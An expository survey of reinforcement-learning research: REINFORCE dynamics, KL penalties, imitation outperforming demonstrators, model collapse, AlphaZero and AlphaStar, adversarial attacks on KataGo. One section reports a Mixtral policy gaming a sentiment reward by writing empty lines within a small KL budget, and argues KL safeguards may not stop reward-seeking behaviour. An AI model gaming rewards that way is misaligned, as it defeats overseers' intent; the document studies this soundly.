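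Training can make the best response less likely when another good response is more common. In an invented example, the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6. A second response has a reward of 0.99 and a probability of 1/2. The remaining third of the probability is spread over very many responses with a reward of 0, so the average reward is about 0.66. REINFORCE raises a response's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average, which is about 0.056 for the best response and 0.164 for the second. The best response's score rises, but the second's rises so much faster that the probability of the best response falls, at a rate of about 3.5% per unit of training time. The training curve doesn't show this decline, because the average reward is still rising.

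Huang and colleagues prove that this effect can become extreme in a more elaborate example. For any tolerance ε up to 1/64, there is a problem on which REINFORCE, before it settles within ε of the best reward, must pass through a policy that needs a number of tries exponential in 1/√ε to find the best response. Tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.01% makes the exponent about ten times larger. The best response becomes so rare that the gradient towards it almost vanishes, so recovery also takes exponentially long. The proof uses exact gradients and gives every response its own score, so the cause can't be bad luck in sampling or interference between problems, although either could make things worse in a real model.

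The result requires graded rewards. With a single prompt and a pass-or-fail verifier, the average reward is the probability of a correct response, so one can't rise while the other falls. Over many prompts, though, the average can still improve while the model gets worse at some of them.

A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The usual penalty depends mainly on the responses a policy still produces, and hardly at all on those it has stopped producing. If a policy drops a response with probability 1/6 and shares that probability among the others in proportion, its KL divergence from the base model is ln(6/5), or about 0.18. With a penalty weight of 0.01, this subtracts 0.0018 from the reward. A much larger weight would preserve the response, but it would also stop the policy from getting within ε of the best reward.

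Reference resets get round this conflict. The trainer applies a strong penalty, improves the policy a little, makes the improved policy the new reference, and repeats. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after t rounds is

π_t(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(tηr(x, y)),

where r is the reward and 1/η is the weight of the penalty. The best response then never loses probability, and the shortfall in reward is at most ln(C_base)/(ηt), where C_base is the base model's average number of tries.

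Real training solves each round only approximately, but Huang and colleagues show that small enough errors change the bound only to ln(2C_base)/(ηT) after T rounds. With C_base = 6 and η = 1, getting within 0.01 of the best reward takes about 250 rounds. On at least 80% of prompts, every policy during training gives the best responses at least half the probability that the base model gave them. For a simplified form of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the number of gradient steps then grows roughly as C_base/ε³ instead of exponentially.

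These full guarantees again assume fixed features and rewards that are linear in them. The number of samples needed also remains proportional to C_base. Resets keep a model from losing good responses that it could already produce, but finding a one-in-a-million response still takes many samples.

### Close to the base model, and still strange

Developers also use the KL penalty as a safeguard against flawed rewards. Keeping the policy near a model of human text should keep its behaviour recognisably human. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail.

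The base model only approximates the people it learned from. Suppose they never take a certain action, but the base model takes it 0.5% of the time because of its uncertainty. A trained policy with the same action probabilities as the base model has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite divergence from the people, because the policy sometimes does what they never do.

Training can then make such behaviour common. Making an event of probability q certain requires a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from the base model, so a total limit of 10 allows this for anything the base model does at least once in about 22,000 tries. A tester who drew 8,192 samples from the base model would miss a 1-in-22,000 event about 69% of the time.

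Cohen and colleagues tested this with the language model Mixtral. One copy wrote a student's lines, and a policy that started from the same model wrote a teacher's. The reward was how positive a separate program rated the student's replies. With a KL budget of 20 for a whole conversation of 256 tokens, or less than 0.08 per token, the teacher learned to write nothing. The student then wrote nothing back, and each empty reply was scored as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few empty lines used most of the budget, because once a transcript contains several, the base model is also likely to produce more. With a budget of 10, the teacher did the same thing less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher above the trained one 85% of the time at a budget of 10 and 89% at 20.

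Their theorem covers an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to short ones. One such explanation is "these people behave normally until some new kind of event, then do whatever earns the most reward". If the event has never happened, the data can't rule this out, so the predictor has to give it some probability. A trained policy can exploit that, and the KL divergence it needs depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep turning up. No real language model is this predictor. The experiment shows a policy switching, within a small KL budget, into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, but it doesn't test the claim that reward-seeking behaviour is simple to describe.

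Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It would consider several plausible explanations of how people act and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The leftover probability would be its chance of asking a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given KL budget of this reference model is also within that budget of the people it imitates. They knew of no practical way to compute the reference model.

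## Can a model that only imitates outperform those it imitates?

A model that only imitates can outperform those it imitates. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the games of weak chess players, and it played better than any of them. The ceiling argument looks strongest in this case because there is no reward. Nothing in the training favours a winning move over a losing one, and under simple assumptions the model's expected score would be the average of the players' scores.

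### Learning chess from weak players

The games came from Lichess, a free chess server that recorded about a billion games from January to October 2023. Zhang and colleagues trained three models, called ChessFormers, on games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The records included the result but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

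The models were rated in games against three levels of Stockfish, a chess program, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, the 1,000 and 1,300 models both reached a rating of about 1,500 (one passage puts the 1,000 model nearer 1,450). At a temperature of 1, where a model plays each move about as often as it predicts the players would, neither beat its cap. The 1,500 model failed to beat its cap even at low temperature.

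Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues took the positions that the 1,000 model reached in 100 games and had Stockfish estimate the model's chance of winning after different moves. The average was 37.8% for moves drawn at a temperature of 1, 38.8% at 0.75 and 40.0% at 0.001. Lowering the temperature hardly mattered in many positions, but in some it added more than five percentage points. A weak player can play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, so a model that avoids such blunders gains a lot.

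Zhang and colleagues think the 1,500 model failed because its training games were less varied. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player in the same way. In positions that came up often enough to compare, players below 1,000 chose the widest range of moves and players below 1,500 the narrowest. This fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only three datasets, and stronger players may also agree more because more of them find the right move. Both successful models also stopped near 1,500, so the 1,500 model may have failed because a network of this size can't play much better than that without seeing the board.

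### How a low temperature takes a vote

Suppose three players each choose the wrong move in a different third of all positions, so each scores 67%. In any position, two of them find the right move and one doesn't, so a perfect imitator of the three gives the right move a probability of 2/3. At a temperature of 1, it also scores 67%.

Lowering the temperature to T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so 2 to 1 in favour of the right move becomes 4 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 1,024 to 1 at T = 0.1. The model then chooses the right move 80% and 99.9% of the time, respectively, although none of the players can do better than 67%.

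Zhang and colleagues proved a general condition for a perfect imitator to outperform its best demonstrator at low sampling temperatures. Sampling from the imitator beats the best demonstrator on average at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always picking the imitator's most probable answer does too. The theorem assumes unlimited data and demonstrators who are all equally likely to have answered any given question. It doesn't establish whether the most popular answer is right.

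Whether an imitator can outperform its demonstrators depends on the errors they make. In one of the paper's examples, a single demonstrator plays the best move some of the time and a random move the rest of the time. With 30 legal moves, a player who moves at random 90% of the time still plays the best move 13% of the time and every other move 3% of the time. An imitator at a temperature near zero would play perfectly, because it would almost always choose the most common move. Human mistakes aren't spread so evenly, because some bad moves are tempting, so the most common move may be a mistake.

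If all three players make the same mistake in the same third of positions, the imitator gives that mistake a probability of 100% there, so it scores 67% at every temperature. Lowering the temperature can even reduce the score. Suppose two players share the mistake and the third is always right. The imitator scores 78% at a temperature of 1, but only 67% at a temperature near zero, because it then chooses the move most players make, which is wrong in a third of positions.

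(In real chess there are often no votes to count. After about 15 moves nearly every position is unique, so the network has to treat similar positions alike. The theorem doesn't cover that step.)

Abreu and colleagues followed up the chess result in a setting where they could control the errors. They invented facts about fictional people and places, gave each simulated expert a partly wrong copy, and then trained a language model on short texts by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most likely answer. The experts' wrong answers were spread over many alternatives, so the right answer was usually the most common even if only 20% of them gave it. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's 20%.

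### Combining what different people know

A model can avoid errors that most people share if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose nine people share a misconception about bail law and each mention it once, while one lawyer explains the rule correctly 20 times. Then 20 of the 29 passages the model learns from are correct, even though nine of the ten people are wrong.

An imitator can outperform its demonstrators even without a low temperature. If the algebra tutor and the geometry tutor from the earlier example each write 90% of the answers in their own subject, a plain imitator scores 90%, while each tutor scores 50%. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two demonstrators, this can happen only if a demonstrator's share of the writing tends to be higher on the test questions where that demonstrator scores better than the other. In their experiments, the model became nearly perfect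 even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own subjects. This condition can fail on the open web, where people often write about things they don't understand.

Some questions can be answered only by combining facts from two people. One expert might know where a woman was born and another which river runs through that town, but neither can say which river runs through her birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on all the single facts, plus 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's knowledge. On two-step questions that no single expert could answer, the model scored 34%. Guessing from simple associations, such as naming the most common river, scored 20%. Training on varied wordings of the single facts raised the result to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised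 it to over 60%.

The model knew nearly all the individual facts, so most of its failures came from not combining them. Writing out the middle step helps because it splits the problem into two questions, each of which some expert could answer. No demonstrator had the resulting answers, so this goes further than removing errors, but each answer follows directly from two facts in the training text. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. Zhang and colleagues, writing about chess, likewise say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

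### Joining the good parts of separate attempts

A system can also combine the good parts of separate attempts at a task into a better policy than any single attempt, if someone has recorded how well each part went. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text, calls this trajectory stitching. A trajectory is the record of one attempt from start to finish.

Suppose one driver takes 10 minutes to reach a bridge and another 30 from there to a customer. A second driver takes 25 minutes to the bridge and 10 from there. Their totals are 40 and 35 minutes, but taking the first driver's route to the bridge and the second driver's route from there would take only 20. An imitator that looks only at its current location would copy each driver half the time on each leg. It would make the 20-minute trip a quarter of the time, by chance, and average 37.5 minutes. Lowering the temperature wouldn't help,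 because both routes are equally likely on each leg.

Value learning finds the better route by working backwards. The best recorded time from the bridge to the destination is 10 minutes, so the bridge gets a value of 10 minutes. The first driver's road to the bridge then gets a value of 10 + 10 = 20 minutes, and the second driver's gets 25 + 10 = 35. The learner needs the times as well as the routes, so this is not pure imitation.

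Decision Transformer is a well-known attempt to do this just by imitating sequences. It learns to predict actions from the reward that followed, so that a user can later ask it for a high reward. Zhang and colleagues mention it as a possible way to beat the best recorded trajectory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that such a model may not reliably produce a combination that no trajectory contains. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) reports a comparison on data that contains only mediocre attempts, in which two models with purely supervised training never beat the best result in the data, while a version with value learning did.

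The recorded attempts don't have to be good. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained a program to schedule jobs on factory machines from a fixed set of earlier schedules. The program learned more from schedules made at random than from those made by a much stronger method, because the random ones tried a wider range of choices. In robotics and video games, random data is usually the worst kind to learn from. Scheduling is an exception because the time each choice adds is known immediately and every schedule takes the same number of steps, so even a bad schedule contains useful information about each choice.

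A program that learns from fixed data can also overestimate choices that the data doesn't include. If the records show that two machines are slow for a job and never show a third, the program may estimate that the third is best when it is really the worst. A program that could experiment would soon correct this error by trying the third machine. Van Remmerden and colleagues' program learns only from records, so they lower its estimates for choices missing from the data, which keeps it close to what somebody has already tried.

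Stitching gets harder when combining learned behaviours leads to situations the agent never met in training. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to carry boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid, then tested them on carrying boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter. The agents collected their own training data, but it never included a diagonal trip. Performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew. An agent could deliver one box while others were still halfway, an arrangement that never came up in training. Larger networks helped more than the choice between learning values step by step and learning them from whole attempts, which suggests that some stitching comes from ordinary generalisation.

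### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Voting and stitching recombine what demonstrators did. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can itself require abilities its writers lacked.

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author can choose the primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the next digits. With large primes, a model that can't factor the product can do little better than guess, while one that could would predict almost every digit. A model could therefore keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by getting better at factoring, well past the author's ability. Similarly, a scientist can run an experiment and write down the result, but a model has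 to predict the result from the earlier part of the paper.

The argument also applies to mistakes. To predict which error a particular person will make, a model needs to represent how that person thinks. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress playing someone error-prone, who can guess that person's errors correctly without being error-prone herself.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that abilities beyond the human level can't lower the loss on human text, but it is much weaker evidence of what training will achieve. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models obviously won't factor large numbers. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and if factoring takes more than that, extra examples won't make it possible in one step. Even an ability the network could learn may lower the loss too little for training to produce it, since text such as lists of factored products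 is a tiny part of the web.

He also concludes that the training task is harder than being a human. A commenter on the post objects that being a human has no fixed difficulty either, because more able people do it better. Another exchange there concerns the difference between a task's best possible score and the score a particular system will reach. I think the narrower claim still holds despite these objections: the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level.

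A model can also understand more than its writing shows. A perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 still makes its sources' mistakes as often as they do. Any better understanding it used to predict those mistakes doesn't show in its output until someone changes the prompt or the temperature, or trains the model on a reward.

### When a model trains on its own output

Imitation can also make models worse, if each model learns from the output of the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The models first lose rare cases, then converge on a narrow distribution that barely resembles the original.

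Sampling is enough to cause this. If a model that learns by counting misses a fact, and the next generation trains only on its output, the fact can never come back. When each generation trains on 1,000 samples, a fact that appears on average once in 1,000 has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first batch and about an 84% chance of being gone by the tenth generation. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if this continues indefinitely, only one value will remain. Each value's chance of being the one that remains equals its initial probability.

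They tested the idea on a small language model with 125 million parameters, which they trained on Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on text from their predecessors, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

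A low temperature helped the chess models play, but it makes this kind of training worse because each generation makes the most common move more likely, whether or not it is right. If two of three players make the same mistake in a position, an imitator gives the right move a probability of 1/3. Sampled at T = 0.5, it plays that move 1/5 of the time. A second model that learns from those games and is sampled the same way plays it 1/17 of the time, and a third model plays it 1/257 of the time.

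Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found the same effect of temperature in small language models trained on children's stories. Error rose faster when each generation sampled at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. Their main point, though, is that collapse depends on discarding the old data. When they kept the original stories and added each generation's output to them, error stayed level or fell. Larger amounts of purely synthetic data only slowed the rise in error, so the benefit didn't come from quantity alone.

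In simple linear models, the difference comes from how the errors add up. If each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, every round adds a similar amount of new error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the newest batch is only 1/i of the total after i rounds, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/i². The total error then stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65 however many rounds there are. In an experiment with images of faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

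Even a bounded error can make a model worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better. A model can stop improving without getting steadily worse, so this doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who ask whether error keeps growing from one generation to the next.

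Another remedy is to filter the output before training on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. Retraining it on its own unfiltered output made the images degenerate. With an outside verifier rejecting poor images, its digits after 40 rounds looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real ones.

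The verifier supplied the extra information and also set the eventual limit. In a linear model, Yi and colleagues prove that repeated filtering moves the model's estimate towards the verifier's. Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 11. A model's estimate that starts at 6 improves until it reaches 10, then gets worse as it continues to 11. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the estimate moves but not where it ends up. It ends up at the true value only if the verifier is unbiased, which is easier to arrange in a game, where the rules determine who won.

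## How did game-playing agents surpass human play?

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go without data from human games. It began by playing at random, and after three days of training it won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo Zero is the main historical counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning can't take a system far beyond its starting data, because it started with no data. But it had several advantages, most of which a language model lacks.

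### AlphaGo began from human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess.

The original AlphaGo first learned from human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the players' moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It correctly predicted 57% of moves in games it hadn't seen. A copy of this network then played against its own earlier versions, and a policy gradient made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less. The copy won over 80% of its games against the network trained only to imitate people. Another network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. Together with a search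 program, these networks beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

The first two stages closely resemble how developers train language models today, with imitation first and then a verified reward. The search worked better when the imitating network proposed the moves than when the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning did. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Coverage matters because a search can still find the best move if the network ranks it fifth, but may never try it if the network gives it almost no probability.

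### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

AlphaGo Zero uses one network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability p to each legal move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training goes round like this:

1. Set the network's internal numbers at random, so that its moves and estimates mean nothing.
2. In each position, run a tree search that uses the network to look ahead. The search produces its own probabilities π for the legal moves.
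3. Draw a move from π, do the same for the other side, and continue until the game ends and the rules determine the winner, z.
4. Adjust the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z.
5. Play new games with the adjusted network.

The improvement comes from the search. It consists of 1,600 simulations, which together take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

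Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)),

where P(a) is the network's probability for move a, N(a) is how often the search has already tried it, N is the total for all moves, and Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that went through it. The constant c sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network estimates its value, and the search adds that estimate to the averages of all the moves that led there. At the end, π is the share of simulations that each move received.

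Suppose the network gives a mediocre move a probability of 95% and a much better move 5%, and simulations through them always return values of 0 and 0.4, respectively. With c = 1, the search first tries the better move after about 19 simulations and spends about 94% of its 1,600 simulations on it. Training then moves the network's probability for that move from 5% towards 94%. A plain policy gradient would have to sample the move and win the game before raising its probability, and would then raise it only slightly.

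Silver and colleagues therefore call the search a "policy improvement operator". Leaving out a term that discourages large weights, the training loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a).

The second part is the same cross-entropy that pretraining minimises. So the network learns its moves by imitating a search that usually plays much better than the network does on its own. When the network improves, the search that uses it improves too, which gives the network better moves to copy.

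At first the network's estimates are noise, so they give the search little guidance. But the rules determine the exact result of any simulation that reaches the end of a game, and each finished game can be used to train the network on who won from every position in it. Late positions are the easiest to learn from because few moves separate them from the result. Once the network evaluates those well, it can help the search evaluate slightly earlier ones.

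### The match results

A second, larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. DeepMind then generalised the method into AlphaZero, which plays chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report its final results in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Stockfish was the champion chess program, Elmo was the champion shogi program, and AlphaGo Master was a version of AlphaGo that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

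| Program | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 100 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | won 91.2% of games |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | won 61% of games |

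The training times look short only because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, an earlier paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), reports that chess training took 44 million games. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and also kept some hand-designed features, so Zero's win over it doesn't cleanly show that human data holds a program back. Master does show that human games needn't limit a program that starts from them, as long as it goes on to generate its own.

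A better comparison used two networks with the same architecture, one trained on human games and the other through self-play. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play network beat it at the game within 24 hours of training.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength also depends on searching while it plays. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The version trained for 40 days scored 5,185 with search, but 3,055 when it played its network's most probable move without searching. That is slightly below the 3,144 scored by the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. The network had learned much of what search finds, but the superhuman Go program is the network and search together.

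DeepMind (2017) announced that the technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". People still supplied the rules, a network shaped like the board, the fact that a rotated Go position is equivalent to the original, and search settings tuned in an earlier run. None of this included information about which moves are good. AlphaZero did not use the rotations and used nearly the same settings for all three games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be general and strong.

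### Why the sampler could travel so far

A program that started with random play and trained only against Lee Sedol would lose practically every game. AlphaGo Zero played against a copy of itself instead, so it won about half its games from the first day. Its opponent improved as it did, which kept its success rate near 50%, where a pass-or-fail result carries the most information. Maths problems don't adjust to a model's ability in this way, so someone has to find easier ones for a weak model to practise on first.

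Every finished game also has a winner, and AlphaGo Zero's games always finished because the program stopped any that reached 722 moves. A language model, by contrast, can write thousands of tokens on a hard problem and receive zero reward every time. But the game results contained little information. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games, and at one bit each their results come to about 0.6 megabytes. Nearly everything else the network learned followed from the rules, which the program had from the start, but it took computation to work out those consequences, just as it takes computation to factor a known number.

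The number of legal moves matters because the search can run only a limited number of simulations. With 250 moves and 1,600 simulations, it could try every move six times. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 400 times as many options at each step, and there may be thousands of steps instead of 150. In practice the gap is smaller, because a pretrained model gives nearly all those tokens a negligible probability. But the model learned those probabilities from human text, so they help least when the right continuation is one that people wouldn't write.

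AlphaGo Zero adds noise before each search to keep the network from narrowing to a few moves too early. The search's starting probabilities are 75% the network's own and 25% random, with most of the random part falling on a few arbitrary moves. A move to which the network gave almost no probability may then start at 5%, which was enough in the example above for the search to reveal that it was good. If the move is bad, the search mostly abandons it before the program plays. AlphaZero scales the noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game. Raising a language model's temperature also makes unusual tokens more likely, but in ordinary sampling nothing checks a token before it becomes part of the response. Over thousands of tokens, some of the random choices will probably be harmful.

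The program also had an exact simulator. The rules specify which position follows each move, so the search could try a line of play, take it back and try another. For a model that only writes text, simulation is even easier than in Go, because the next state is the text so far plus one token. Judging an unfinished response is harder. AlphaGo Zero learned to evaluate unfinished games from millions of finished ones, all with the same rules and the same goal. A system that learned in the same way to judge whether half a proof is promising would need examples of successful proofs, and it lacks these on the hardest problems. Tasks that involve people or laboratory equipment may also have no exact simulator.

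Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. It applies less directly to proving theorems, which has no natural opponent.

### Did the programs find ideas that people lacked?

A program could beat every human player without any new ideas, by playing ordinary good moves and making fewer mistakes, as the imitation-trained chess models did among weak players. Showing that self-play found something unknown requires looking at the programs' moves.

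Much of what these agents learned was already familiar to human players. In chess, AlphaZero discovered all 12 of the most popular human openings by itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could read many human chess concepts off the network's internal activity, although it had not trained on any human games. In Go, AlphaGo Zero discovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later came to prefer variations that Silver and colleagues describe as previously unknown. It also learned in an unusual order. Human beginners learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

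Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero systematically and teach them to people. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and looked for directions that explain why the search settles on a particular plan. They kept only concepts that were both teachable and novel. A concept counted as teachable if another AI system that didn't know it could learn it and use it to solve a task. To test novelty, they compared the network's internal activity on AlphaZero's games and on human games, and kept concepts containing information that the human games lacked. The human games had more varied board positions, so greater variety in AlphaZero's games doesn't explain the difference.

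Four of the world's top grandmasters tried chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices in positions that illustrated the same concepts and were tested again. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its choices. In one position, most players would continue attacking on the kingside by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side, and according to its search this is the only plan that keeps the advantage. Schut and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the study in 2025.

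This is good evidence that AlphaZero had picked up ideas that strong players could recognise and use but hadn't been using. It is less certain how new those ideas were. The novelty test relies on AlphaZero's own network, which trained on AlphaZero's games and may simply represent them in more detail. The study also counts new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, and many of the concepts combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual human principles. Four players is a small sample, and agreeing with AlphaZero isn't the same as winning more games. Nobody has solved chess, so the concepts can't be checked against perfect play. But the puzzles show that at least part of AlphaZero's advantage consists of ideas people can learn, not just faster calculation.

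### Losing to opponents who play badly

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned largely by self-play and plays at a superhuman level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to defeat it, and these won more than 97% of their games. They won by leading KataGo into situations where it made serious blunders, rather than by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without computer help.

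Coverage theory helps explain how both facts can be true. Self-play mostly produces positions that two sensible players would reach. Suppose one kind of position makes up one in 100,000 of the network's training positions, but an opponent can create it in half of all games. The concentrability coefficient is then at least 50,000, so even a very small average training error puts almost no limit on the error in these games. The weakness also barely affects the program's rating, because ordinary opponents rarely create such positions.

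Search doesn't necessarily fix this. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel out because a tree search averages over many evaluations. But errors won't cancel out if the network misjudges a whole class of positions in the same way.

Wang and colleagues found that the core vulnerability persisted even in versions of KataGo whose training games included their attack. One possible reason is that the extra games teach the program about the particular positions in them, while an opponent that is still learning can look for similar ones.

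### Why AlphaStar needed a league

DeepMind had faced a related problem in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. Its agent, AlphaStar, chose among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game took thousands of actions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe the training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

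Starting from random play did not work for AlphaStar. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will at first do worse if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps needed to use them well. So AlphaStar first imitated 971,000 recorded human games, and during reinforcement learning a KL penalty discouraged it from straying from the imitating policy. In smaller test runs, an agent without any human data reached an Elo rating of 149, compared with 418 for the game's "very easy" computer opponent and 1,540 for the agent with all the human data. This reliance on human data makes AlphaStar a closer parallel to a language model than AlphaGo Zero is.

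An agent that trains only against its latest copy can also go round in circles. If early attacks beat rapid expansion, rapid expansion beats heavy defence, and heavy defence beats early attacks, the agent can cycle through the three indefinitely, forgetting each strategy as it learns the next. AlphaGo Zero had not shown this problem, but StarCraft has many strategies that beat one another in cycles. In the test runs, pure self-play produced an agent with a respectable rating of 1,519, but on average it won only 46% of games against the earlier version it did worst against. When half of the training games were against earlier versions, that figure rose to 71%.

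The full system trained against a league of opponents that eventually included almost 900 saved players. The main agents played about half their games against past players, with more games against those they tended to lose to. If an opponent's weight is the square of the agent's chance of losing, then three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time receive about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games. The league also contained exploiters, which didn't have to be good at StarCraft in general. Some trained only to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and others looked for strategies that no one in the league could beat. The exploiters served much the same purpose as the opponents that Wang and colleagues later built for KataGo, but they were part of the training process. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating in the test runs from 1,540 to 1,824.

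After 44 days, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, while the version that only imitated people had ranked above 84%. AlphaStar was therefore far better than the average player it learned from, but this doesn't show that it could beat the best. Vinyals and colleagues caution that their tests, played under an anonymous account, don't directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who could play it repeatedly to find weaknesses.

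Human data doesn't set a fixed limit on how well a program can play games. AlphaGo Master started from human data and went on to beat the best professionals, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed human play without using any. Both could improve this far because each round of training changed which positions came up in the next. But self-play gives a program little practice in positions that neither side has a reason to create, and the program can remain surprisingly weak in them even when it beats every ordinary opponent.

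## Do language models solve problems after reinforcement learning that their base models could not?

In published tests that give both models hundreds or thousands of tries, models trained with reinforcement learning seldom solve problems that their base models cannot. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues found that trained models are ahead on the first try, but that base models catch up and then overtake them as the number of tries grows. Later comparisons mostly agree, although some experiments with other tasks or training methods report that trained models solve problems their base models could not. Researchers also disagree about the measure, pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k tries), because it can hide part of what training adds.

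### Base models catch up with more tries

For maths, Yue and colleagues mainly used purely pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They compared each with a version that another team had trained with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Both models in each pair used the same prompt with no worked examples, a temperature of 0.6, and a limit of 16,384 tokens per response.

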